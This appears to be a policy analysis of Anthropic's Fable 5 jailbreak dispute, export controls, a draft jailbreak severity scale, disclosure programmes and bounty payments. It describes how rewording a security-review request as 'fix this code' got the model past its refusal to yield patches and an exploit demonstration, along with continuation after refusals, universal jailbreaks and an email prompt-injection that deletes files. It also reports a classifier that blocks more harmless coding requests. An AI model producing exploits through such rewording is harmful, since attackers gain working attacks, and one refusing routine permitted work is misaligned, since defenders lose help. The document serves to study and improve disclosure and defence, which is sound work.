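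### From launch to export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards had to prevent the public from using the most dangerous part of that ability.

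When the classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 handles it, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained. In early use, at least 95% of sessions ran without switching models. SecurityWeek reported that outsiders in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours testing the classifiers before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made early progress towards one, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*.

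Shortly after the release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions. Pliny posted screenshots and said the method had produced useful information on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after a refusal, which doesn't switch off the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

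This argument was partly about the word "jailbreak". Anthropic's spokesperson reserved it for methods that get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. Three weeks later, Anthropic used the word for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and described a class of minor jailbreaks that are very unlikely to release anything harmful. By that broader definition, Pliny could have found a jailbreak and Anthropic could still be right that it hardly mattered.

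Researchers at Amazon made the finding that led to the controls. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, described their paper in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* after Anthropic showed it to her privately. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the patches, which took several manual steps.

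A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the patch to locate the flaw. The test scripts are arguably more sensitive, because a script that checks a patch by running the attack it should stop can also work as an exploit against an unpatched system. Anthropic confirmed that in one case Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding in a call with the White House, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026). On June 12, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and it shut off both models for everyone.

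### The case for and against the controls

The administration reportedly reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. That worry was reasonable, because the model was extremely capable at hacking and outsiders had got past some of its safeguards within days. Officials who can't tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one have some reason to shut everything off until they can. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release, as quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

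Moussouris thought the Amazon researchers had recorded routine defensive work. Defenders need a model that can fix the bugs in a file, explain why the fix matters and write tests to confirm that it works. She called this the most valuable thing AI can do for defensive security, and she thought Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could review code similarly. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon paper, so the letter is better evidence about AI models in general than about the paper's finding.

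Moussouris had read it, but Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer. Willison quotes her as saying that Anthropic wasn't paying her. Choosing her may also have made matters worse, because Kahn relays an unnamed official's comment that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat".

Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. This is the best evidence that the finding was minor, and anyone with the report could check it. But publicly known and deliberately planted flaws are probably easier to find than the ones that made Mythos notable, so the comparison doesn't show what Fable 5 would have produced if asked to "fix this code" when the flaws were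 harder to find.

On the published evidence, the critics of the controls have the better case. Cutting off two models worldwide was a very large response to output that Haiku 4.5 could match. The government also imposed no export controls after an apparently broader failure in April 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). GPT-5.5 was less capable, which may justify some difference in treatment, but nobody had set out in advance how much. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may warrant export restrictions, told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards.

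### The return of Fable 5

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If it blocked exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that do get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors for patterns of misuse. A bigger limitation is that the figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a new way of asking.

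Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the researchers disagreed with their own department, which had treated the safeguards as inadequate in its export controls.

Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. In a later post, Moussouris still objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that block defenders.

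### Why a common score would help

Companies and governments rate ordinary software flaws on a shared severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A vendor and a government agency that see a 9.8 both know roughly what it means. Anthropic says jailbreaks have no equivalent, so developers have no agreed way to decide which findings are most urgent, and governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

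0DIN, which pays bounties for flaws in AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10, according to its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, which had reached version 0.8. But neither system had become a standard that both Anthropic and the Commerce Department used.

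Severity scores will likely remain necessary. Anthropic thinks that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. If some jailbreaks will always exist, finding one can't be enough reason to withdraw a model.

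Officials could misuse a jailbreak score by treating it as the whole decision, as happened with CVSS. US federal agencies long used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, but the scores measure how bad a flaw could be in theory and don't account for whether anyone is exploiting it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has now replaced those deadlines with a decision method that considers more of the circumstances.

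### How the draft scale works

Anthropic published the draft in early July 2026. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a real problem.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
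| Breadth | How many targets, tasks and types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

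Capability gain concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponization concerns prompting skill. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter and 50 retries but produces an attack few professionals could write would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. False alarms lower the capability gain score because the attacker needs expertise to filter them out. This would be the case if a jailbroken model listed 100 vulnerabilities and only three were real.

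The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If "several" means five, a level 4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as one at level 1.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0, even if it is public, takes no effort and works on everything. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic says an assessor might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough to require a response on its own, there is no near-term fix, or the jailbreak is much worse in combination with other unfixed problems.

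Anthropic's examples span the scale, from 0 for help with a textbook SQL injection (a common attack on databases) to 4 for a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

### The same output at two dates

Log4Shell shows how much the rating depends on what else is available. The flaw let attackers take over a server by getting its logging software to record a specially written line of text. In Anthropic's December 2021 example, the capability gain is large, and the assessor then scores the other axes.

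If the technique found only Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth. If it also needed expert prompting and stayed secret, nearly all of its score would come from capability gain, and the calculated level might look too low for a flaw that exposed servers around the world. The power to raise a level addresses this, and Anthropic specifically mentions using it for a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even when the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

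CJS rates what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. In the present-day example, the capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops at once. Log4Shell has kept its maximum CVSS base score of 10, however, because CVSS rates the flaw itself.

### Rating the Amazon finding

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would also rate 0, because weaker models could produce the same output. An official who believed that Fable 5 had given attackers something new would score the capability gain at 1 or more and continue to the remaining axes, which make the finding look much worse. "Fix this code" probably works on many kinds of vulnerability, so it would score high for breadth. The prompt takes no skill, although the manual steps that followed would lower the score for ease. Almost anyone could find it by accident, which suggests a high score for discoverability.

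A one-point disagreement on capability gain could therefore change a finding's rating from informational to fairly serious. The scale wouldn't have resolved that disagreement, but it would have shown that the first thing to check was whether weaker models could do the same. Running the report's code through a few other models shouldn't take long, and officials could have asked for that test before imposing the controls.

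Under Anthropic's own categories, the finding may not have been entirely routine. In July, Anthropic listed what Fable 5's classifiers should block and allow. It classed fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, and finding ones that other models can find as low-risk. But it put exploit development in the high-risk group that Fable 5 should block, and the Amazon researchers obtained one exploit demonstration. Anthropic would presumably reply that an exploit any model can write adds nothing, but that reply also depends on a judgement about capability gain.

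### The HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it also opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers can report possible hacking jailbreaks of the model. Until then, it had asked them to email such findings.

Anthropic asks for "potential cyber jailbreaks" and doesn't mention a list of test questions or require the technique to be universal, so a narrow finding like Amazon's should be eligible. The categories that Anthropic's cyber classifiers cover are probably the best guide to the scope. Getting Fable 5 to write ransomware would clearly count, but getting it to solve captchas or cheat at games probably wouldn't, because the classifiers don't cover those uses. Anthropic also excludes techniques for revealing Claude's system prompts, which it publishes itself. Participants may need help from another model, since Anthropic lists bug bounty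 work among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block.

Anthropic invited submissions from security researchers in general and mentioned no application or vetting. It said it would review submissions but didn't mention a reward. If the programme pays nothing, it is a reporting channel rather than a bug bounty in the usual sense. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any results.

Anthropic says a new team will monitor the main submission channels around the clock. It says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems.

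The scale could make a public jailbreak programme much easier to run, because the rule on capability gain lets triagers close trivial reports quickly. They can put the underlying request to a weaker model, and if it gives an equally good answer, the report rates 0. Much of that work could be automatic. Reports of expert-level attacks would still take time, because somebody has to check that the attack works and that no existing tool can match it.

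### Who uses the scale

Anthropic is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their work includes a standard definition of a universal jailbreak, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic didn't name OpenAI as a partner, but it invited other model developers to join.

None of these four companies appears to have announced that it uses the scale to rate jailbreaks of its own models. As of November 22, 2026, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft. CJS levels can help Anthropic set priorities, but until other developers use the scale, a government can't use the levels to judge whether a jailbreak of Fable 5 is worse than one of a competing model.

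### Weak points in the draft

Anthropic wrote the scale and would use it to rate its own models. The company has a strong interest in low ratings, since a jailbreak it considered minor took Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks. The rule against lowering a level gives limited protection because it applies only after somebody has scored the axes, so an assessor who wanted a low rating could score the capability gain at zero.

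Resilient Cyber argues that a framework owned by the companies under evaluation will lack credibility, and suggests that a body such as OWASP should maintain it. That would help, but who scores each finding matters more. CAISI seems well placed to check the capability gain, since Anthropic has promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

The comparison with existing tools makes sense for a single finding. If every scanner detects a flaw, stopping Fable 5 from finding it would inconvenience defenders and hardly slow attackers. But if every developer makes this comparison, they can all underrate the same risk. Suppose jailbreaks can get the same exploit from four companies' models and nothing else can write it. Each company can point to the other three and rate its own jailbreak at 0, even though fixing all four models would deny attackers the exploit.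 0DIN's formula avoids this problem by giving a jailbreak a higher score the more vendors and models it affects.

Anthropic's draft also doesn't specify whether existing tools include competitors' models that have been jailbroken, or only those with working safeguards. The choice could make a large difference to ratings. FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). If a jailbroken Gemini counts as an existing tool, weak safeguards at Google would lower the ratings of jailbreaks of Anthropic's models.

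A better baseline would include scanners, public exploit tools and models whose weights anyone can download, because no company can withdraw them. It would exclude anything a competitor's model does only after a jailbreak.

A jailbreak's rating also depends on the date, because the baseline moves. A jailbreak that rates 3 in July could rate 0 in December if another company has released a stronger model by then. If a company pays by CJS level, it should use the baseline from the day the researcher reported the jailbreak. Otherwise, the researcher could lose the reward because triage was slow.

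Discoverability probably has too much influence on the total. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A jailbreak that gives experts devastating new abilities, works on everything and takes no effort would score 12 if a trusted researcher kept it secret. A public jailbreak that is equally broad and easy but helps attackers only slightly (a capability gain of 1) would score 13. The secret one is surely more urgent to fix, because somebody else may find it. An assessor could raise its level, but the rating shouldn't depend on discretion. The axis is also ambiguous for a finding like Amazon's, which was easy enough to count as public even while the researchers kept it private.

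Resilient Cyber also criticises the draft for ignoring where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The setting matters less in the cases Anthropic has in mind, where the attacker usually wants hacking help and can choose which product to use.

A more serious omission is that Anthropic's draft doesn't specify what a government should do at each level. Anthropic could treat a level 2 jailbreak as something to fix within a month while officials treated it as grounds for export controls. To avoid another shutdown like the one in June, the two sides would need to agree in advance on what level would lead the government to consider restricting a model and who would confirm the rating.

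## Who may take part and what they may publish

Anyone can report a hacking jailbreak to Anthropic's Fable 5 programme without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), but Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) contrast this programme with the biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay but are limited to selected participants and require secrecy. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several of them.

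### Who can join

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is public, and Anthropic's February 2025 demo let anyone attack its classifiers. Public programmes can still restrict who takes part. Anthropic's ordinary security bounty, for example, excludes people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions.

OpenAI asks applicants to its biology bounty for their name, affiliation and experience. Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account, and those accepted sign an NDA. For the GPT-5.5 round in April 2026, OpenAI also invited people from a vetted list of biology red-teamers. It hasn't published its selection criteria, so independent researchers can't tell how much the lack of an affiliation matters. The account requirement may keep out some good candidates, since people who practise jailbreaking are more likely than most to lose their accounts.

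Anthropic calls its classifier rounds invite-only, but researchers can apply for an invitation, so the procedure is much like OpenAI's. Anthropic looks for applicants with experience in AI security or proven skill at jailbreaking language models. In August 2024, it said it planned to open the initiative more widely. The demo opened it more widely for a week, but the rounds that began in May 2025 were again by invitation.

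Anthropic attributed its limits on entry to staff time, saying in 2025 that they let it give participants timely feedback. OpenAI gives no reason in its notices, but the most likely one is that the subject is dangerous. Vetting lets OpenAI control who sees its questions and who learns which answers passed, which is feedback a real attacker would lack. It can't stop a malicious person from attacking ChatGPT, which anyone can use.

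Neither reason rules out open entry. Anthropic's demo was open despite its dangerous subject, and its automatic grader saved staff time. But a jailbroken model from 2026 could give an attacker much more help than the one in the demo, so vetting makes sense for biology today. It is harder to justify where a leaked answer would do little damage.

### What selection costs

A company that selects researchers for known skills can miss people with unexpected ones. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists attacks that outside researchers found after models were on the market. Some used persuasion techniques, and others used languages for which models have little training data. A company looking for biologists or experienced jailbreakers might not choose someone who speaks one of those languages.

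A larger group of testers is also more likely to include someone with a rare skill. If an attack depends on a skill that one tester in 200 has, a group of 50 chosen without regard to that skill has about a 22% chance of including someone who has it. An open crowd of 1,000 has a better than 99% chance.

Selection may also favour people with connections. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees makes it easier to get into the company's programmes, while other applicants may never hear back. This impression comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, a sample they acknowledge is skewed. OpenAI's rolling applications help a little, because applicants who miss the first group can join a later one. OpenAI could do more to address the suspicion by publishing how many people apply, how many get in and what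 it looks for.

### What participants may publish

The NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round covered every prompt, model response, finding and communication. OpenAI's published rules mention no end date for it and no exception for flaws the company has fixed. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's biology programme explicitly bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent. Participants in either programme therefore can't count on being able to publish after a fix.

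The rules for ordinary security flaws are looser. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but they need its written permission first, and it sets no deadline for giving it. OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the flaw is fixed or sufficiently mitigated, then works out a disclosure timeline with them. OpenAI doesn't mention publication in its Safety Bug Bounty announcement, but similar terms seem likely because that bounty shares most of its rules with the security bounty.

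OpenAI allows itself more freedom to publish when it finds flaws in other companies' software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing. But it may publish without consent if, for example, the vendor doesn't respond or hasn't acted with appropriate diligence. OpenAI's published rules for its biology bounty don't give participants this option.

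Part of the difference comes from the subject matter. Companies have good reasons to keep prompts and answers secret, since variants of a jailbreak may still work after the fix, and instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous after the company has blocked the prompt that produced them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers. This seems better because it would withhold most of what an attacker could use while letting outsiders learn whether the safeguards failed.

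The current agreements may also put off capable testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter who worked on similar problems and thought that signing one was "a lot to ask". They also quote Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, who can't see why anyone would sign an NDA to report a company's flaws with no certainty of payment. A few comments aren't enough to estimate how many people stay away, but OpenAI could get a rough figure by counting the applicants who withdraw when they see the agreement.

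### When testing breaks the terms of service

Jailbreaking a model breaks the company's terms of service, even if the only aim is to report the flaw. The company can close the account or, in principle, sue. Longpre and colleagues identify two US laws it might sue under: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works.

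Account suspensions are the more immediate risk. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or justification, who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarized existing images. Without refunds, such suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

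People a company admits to a private bounty presumably have its permission to attack the model. Researchers who test without an invitation are at risk because, until they submit a report, their requests look much like an attacker's.

The usual safe harbour may not cover someone who reports a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises no legal action over good-faith research but excludes adversarial testing of the company's models. Anthropic invites jailbreak reports by email but doesn't clearly extend the promise to the people who send them. The promise also covers only legal action, so Anthropic could keep it and still close the researcher's account. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith.

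Anthropic (2026) still lists an email address for jailbreak reports, which researchers outside the bounties can use, but an email address doesn't protect the sender or guarantee a reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument that these researchers have nowhere safe to report a biology jailbreak is therefore fair, though it would be too strong if it meant they had no address to write to.

### The case for wider protection

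Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research into any behaviour the usage policy forbids, as long as the researcher follows the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account, with a transparent appeal if the company suspends it by mistake. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith.

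Criminals might claim to be researchers. Under the paper's proposal, protection would depend on what people did, judged afterwards, so someone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules wouldn't qualify. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine the whole record, but less well for decisions about suspending accounts. If a stranger is asking how to culture a virus, the company has to decide whether to intervene before it knows whether the person will report what they find, and although it can restore a suspended account later, it can't take back an answer it has already given.

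Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to handle this. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. Meta already uses the University of Michigan as an intermediary for access to its social media data. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts and offer an appeal, ideally with independent review. Advance approval suits biology, but appeals should be enough for research on bias or bad medical advice, where leaving the wrong account open for a week does little harm.

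The lack of protection also affects what people study. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers may avoid the most dangerous subjects and choose milder attacks that are less likely to get them banned. Meta's Llama models were popular partly because researchers could download and test them without an account that could be banned. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued to US policymakers that AI safety research lacked the encouragement Congress gives to security research.

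A follow-up by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed shared flaw reports in a common format and coordinated disclosure across developers. A researcher could then describe a flaw once, and every affected company would get the same information.

### What companies have adopted

In response to an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" before the paper came out. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. The word "academic", for instance, might exclude a hobbyist who finds a serious jailbreak.

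In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies on its platform can adopt. Companies that adopt the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promise not to sue over good-faith research, even if the researcher bypassed technical protections. They also waive, on a limited basis, terms of service that would interfere with the research. This should remove the usual ground for closing a researcher's account, although the statement contains no explicit promise about accounts.

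HackerOne lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* among the recommendations behind the new standard. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could protect jailbreak research and still refuse to pay for jailbreaks.

HackerOne also holds that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith. Anthropic, one of its customers, still reserved "final and sole discretion" in its May 2026 security bounty rules, wording much like that criticized by Longpre and colleagues two years earlier. The AI safe harbour entry is blank in HackerOne's record of those rules, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic hadn't adopted it. OpenAI runs its public bounties on Bugcrowd, so HackerOne's safe harbour setting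 doesn't apply to them.

Company promises don't bind prosecutors. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026), HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said that policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For example, someone testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm isn't obviously doing security research.

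Companies have done less about independent access. OpenAI and Anthropic still choose the participants in their own jailbreak bounties. Longpre and colleagues proposed giving universities or non-profits a role in selection, but neither company appears to have done so.

### Which findings enter the public record

Security researchers track software flaws through CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public list that gives each flaw its own identifier. OpenAI can assign these identifiers to flaws in its own products, but its November 2025 policy excludes model safety issues such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. The policy directs people to separate channels for those issues.

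Many of OpenAI's security flaws won't appear on the CVE list, because OpenAI generally assigns identifiers only to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers. A serious vulnerability in the desktop version of Codex could get an identifier, for example, but an equally serious one in ChatGPT's servers usually wouldn't. Most findings from the Safety Bug Bounty probably won't be listed either.

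The rule is sensible in one respect, since a CVE entry lists the vulnerable versions of a program so that people can update, and users can't update a model on OpenAI's servers. But outsiders also use the CVE list to count flaws, and researchers use it to prove what they found. OpenAI offers to name people who report security flaws in its advisories and on its CVE page, while someone who finds a biology jailbreak under an NDA may have nothing to show a future employer.

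Public statistics could replace some of what is missing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest publishing how many jailbreaks people report for each model, how severe they are and how long they take to fix. These figures would let customers compare companies.

### One jailbreak on three companies' models

A researcher in OpenAI's biology bounty might find a prompt that also works on Anthropic's and Google's models. Once the researcher reports it to OpenAI, OpenAI's NDA covers the finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether such agreements let the researcher warn the other two companies.

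OpenAI could warn them itself. All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose other members are Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks. Its *Progress Update* (2026) says they have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks in confidence. However, the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum hasn't said how many jailbreaks members share or how quickly. Outsiders wouldn't know whether OpenAI had shared this prompt.

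The agreement also makes the NDA harder to defend. If OpenAI is willing to share jailbreaks with Anthropic and Google in confidence, it has little safety reason to stop the person who found one from doing the same. An exception to the NDA would let that person warn other affected developers directly, whether or not OpenAI chose to.

A researcher outside the bounties has more freedom but fewer places to report a finding. They could email Anthropic, which asks researchers to report security flaws separately to every affected AI company. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools, they found no way to describe a jailbreak method rather than a particular bad answer, and they got no acknowledgement. Google might therefore receive a report of one bad answer without learning that the same prompt worked on two competitors' models.

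A neutral organization could contact all three. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute in the US, has done this for software flaws since 1988. It receives a report, works with every affected vendor on a fix, then publishes an advisory. In July 2026, FLARE-AI researchers released an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and will work only if AI companies respond.

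The table shows who would learn of the jailbreak by each route. The Fable 5 channel would apply only if the prompt produced hacking help.

| Where the researcher reports it | Who learns first | How the other developers could learn | When the public could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | OpenAI | OpenAI shares it, or lets the researcher do so | With OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's biology programme | Anthropic | Anthropic shares it, or lets the researcher do so | With Anthropic's consent |
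| Anthropic's email address for jailbreaks | Anthropic | The researcher or Anthropic tells them | When the researcher decides to publish |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 channel | Anthropic | The researcher or Anthropic tells them | At a time agreed with Anthropic |
| CERT/CC, through FLARE-AI | CERT/CC | CERT/CC contacts them | After a fix or an agreed delay |

Governments wouldn't automatically hear of it through any of these routes. The Frontier Model Forum treats sharing information between companies as separate from reporting incidents to authorities.

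Developers outside the Forum are even less likely to find out. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies, but for now a company like xAI, which makes Grok, depends mostly on researchers who contact it directly. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply.

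## What the programmes pay

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays at most $7,500 per report, which is low compared with the alternatives. OpenAI set that limit in March 2026 and doesn't appear to have changed it. Google offers up to $20,000 before bonuses for attacks on its AI products, and Microsoft's maximum for Copilot was $30,000 in 2025. OpenAI's security and biology bounties also pay several times more than its safety programme.

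| Programme | Highest reward | What determines the payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety | $7,500 | Severity, reproducibility and clear recommended fixes, at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI security | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Severity, with bonuses for report quality and loyalty |
| OpenAI biology | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | $15,000 | Number of questions answered |
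| Anthropic, February 2025 | $20,000 | First universal jailbreak; $10,000 for the first entrant to clear every level by any method |
| Anthropic, from May 2025 | $25,000, later $35,000 | Number of questions answered, later with a bonus for detail |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 hacking jailbreaks | None announced | Not applicable |
| Google AI | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Effect of the attack, with bonuses |
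| Microsoft Copilot | $30,000 in 2025 | Severity |

The gap matters most to people who work on prompt injection, because all three companies with public AI bounties pay for it in some form. For example, a researcher might hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant delete the recipient's files. The attack could fall in the best-paid category if it worked on Google's assistant, but it could earn at most $7,500 on ChatGPT unless OpenAI's triagers moved it to the security bounty. This gives researchers a good reason to study Google's assistant first.

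### What researchers have received

The maximum reward is a poor guide to what a researcher will probably earn. A few days after the Safety Bug Bounty opened, Bugcrowd showed two rewarded reports with an average payment of $500, according to Quinn. The security bounty had rewarded 417 reports since 2023, and its payments over the previous three months averaged $590.95. These averages were about 7% of the safety bounty's maximum reward and about 0.6% of the security bounty's, which was then $100,000.

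Two payments are too few to judge the safety programme by. Simple, minor flaws are quick to confirm, so they tend to be rewarded first, and the average payment may well have risen since.

The security figure is more informative, but an average doesn't show how widely payments vary. If 19 researchers received $280 each and one received $6,500, the average would be $591, more than twice what most of them earned.

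OpenAI had rewarded about 12 security reports a month since 2023. At that pace, and with an average payment of $591, it would spend about $21,000 in three months, less than half of one biology prize. The true figure for early 2026 may be a few times higher, since the number of rewarded reports apparently rose from 409 to 417 within days of the safety launch. Even so, it would be a tiny expense for a company of OpenAI's size.

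Serious findings have earned more than the average but far less than the maximum. For example, OpenAI paid Uzonyi $2,000 for the P1 report of apparently leaked medical information.

### OpenAI's increase in November 2026

OpenAI had already raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, as it announced in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). Only "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" qualified for the higher amount. A year later the average payment was still under $600, so the increase had done little for most researchers.

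The November 2026 increase should make more difference because it raised the ordinary reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. Pogorelec reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, Codex or the API can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base limit for exceptional critical findings stayed at $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. Pogorelec doesn't mention an increase for low-severity flaws. If those make up most of the rewarded reports, the average payment will rise much less than the rewards for more serious flaws.

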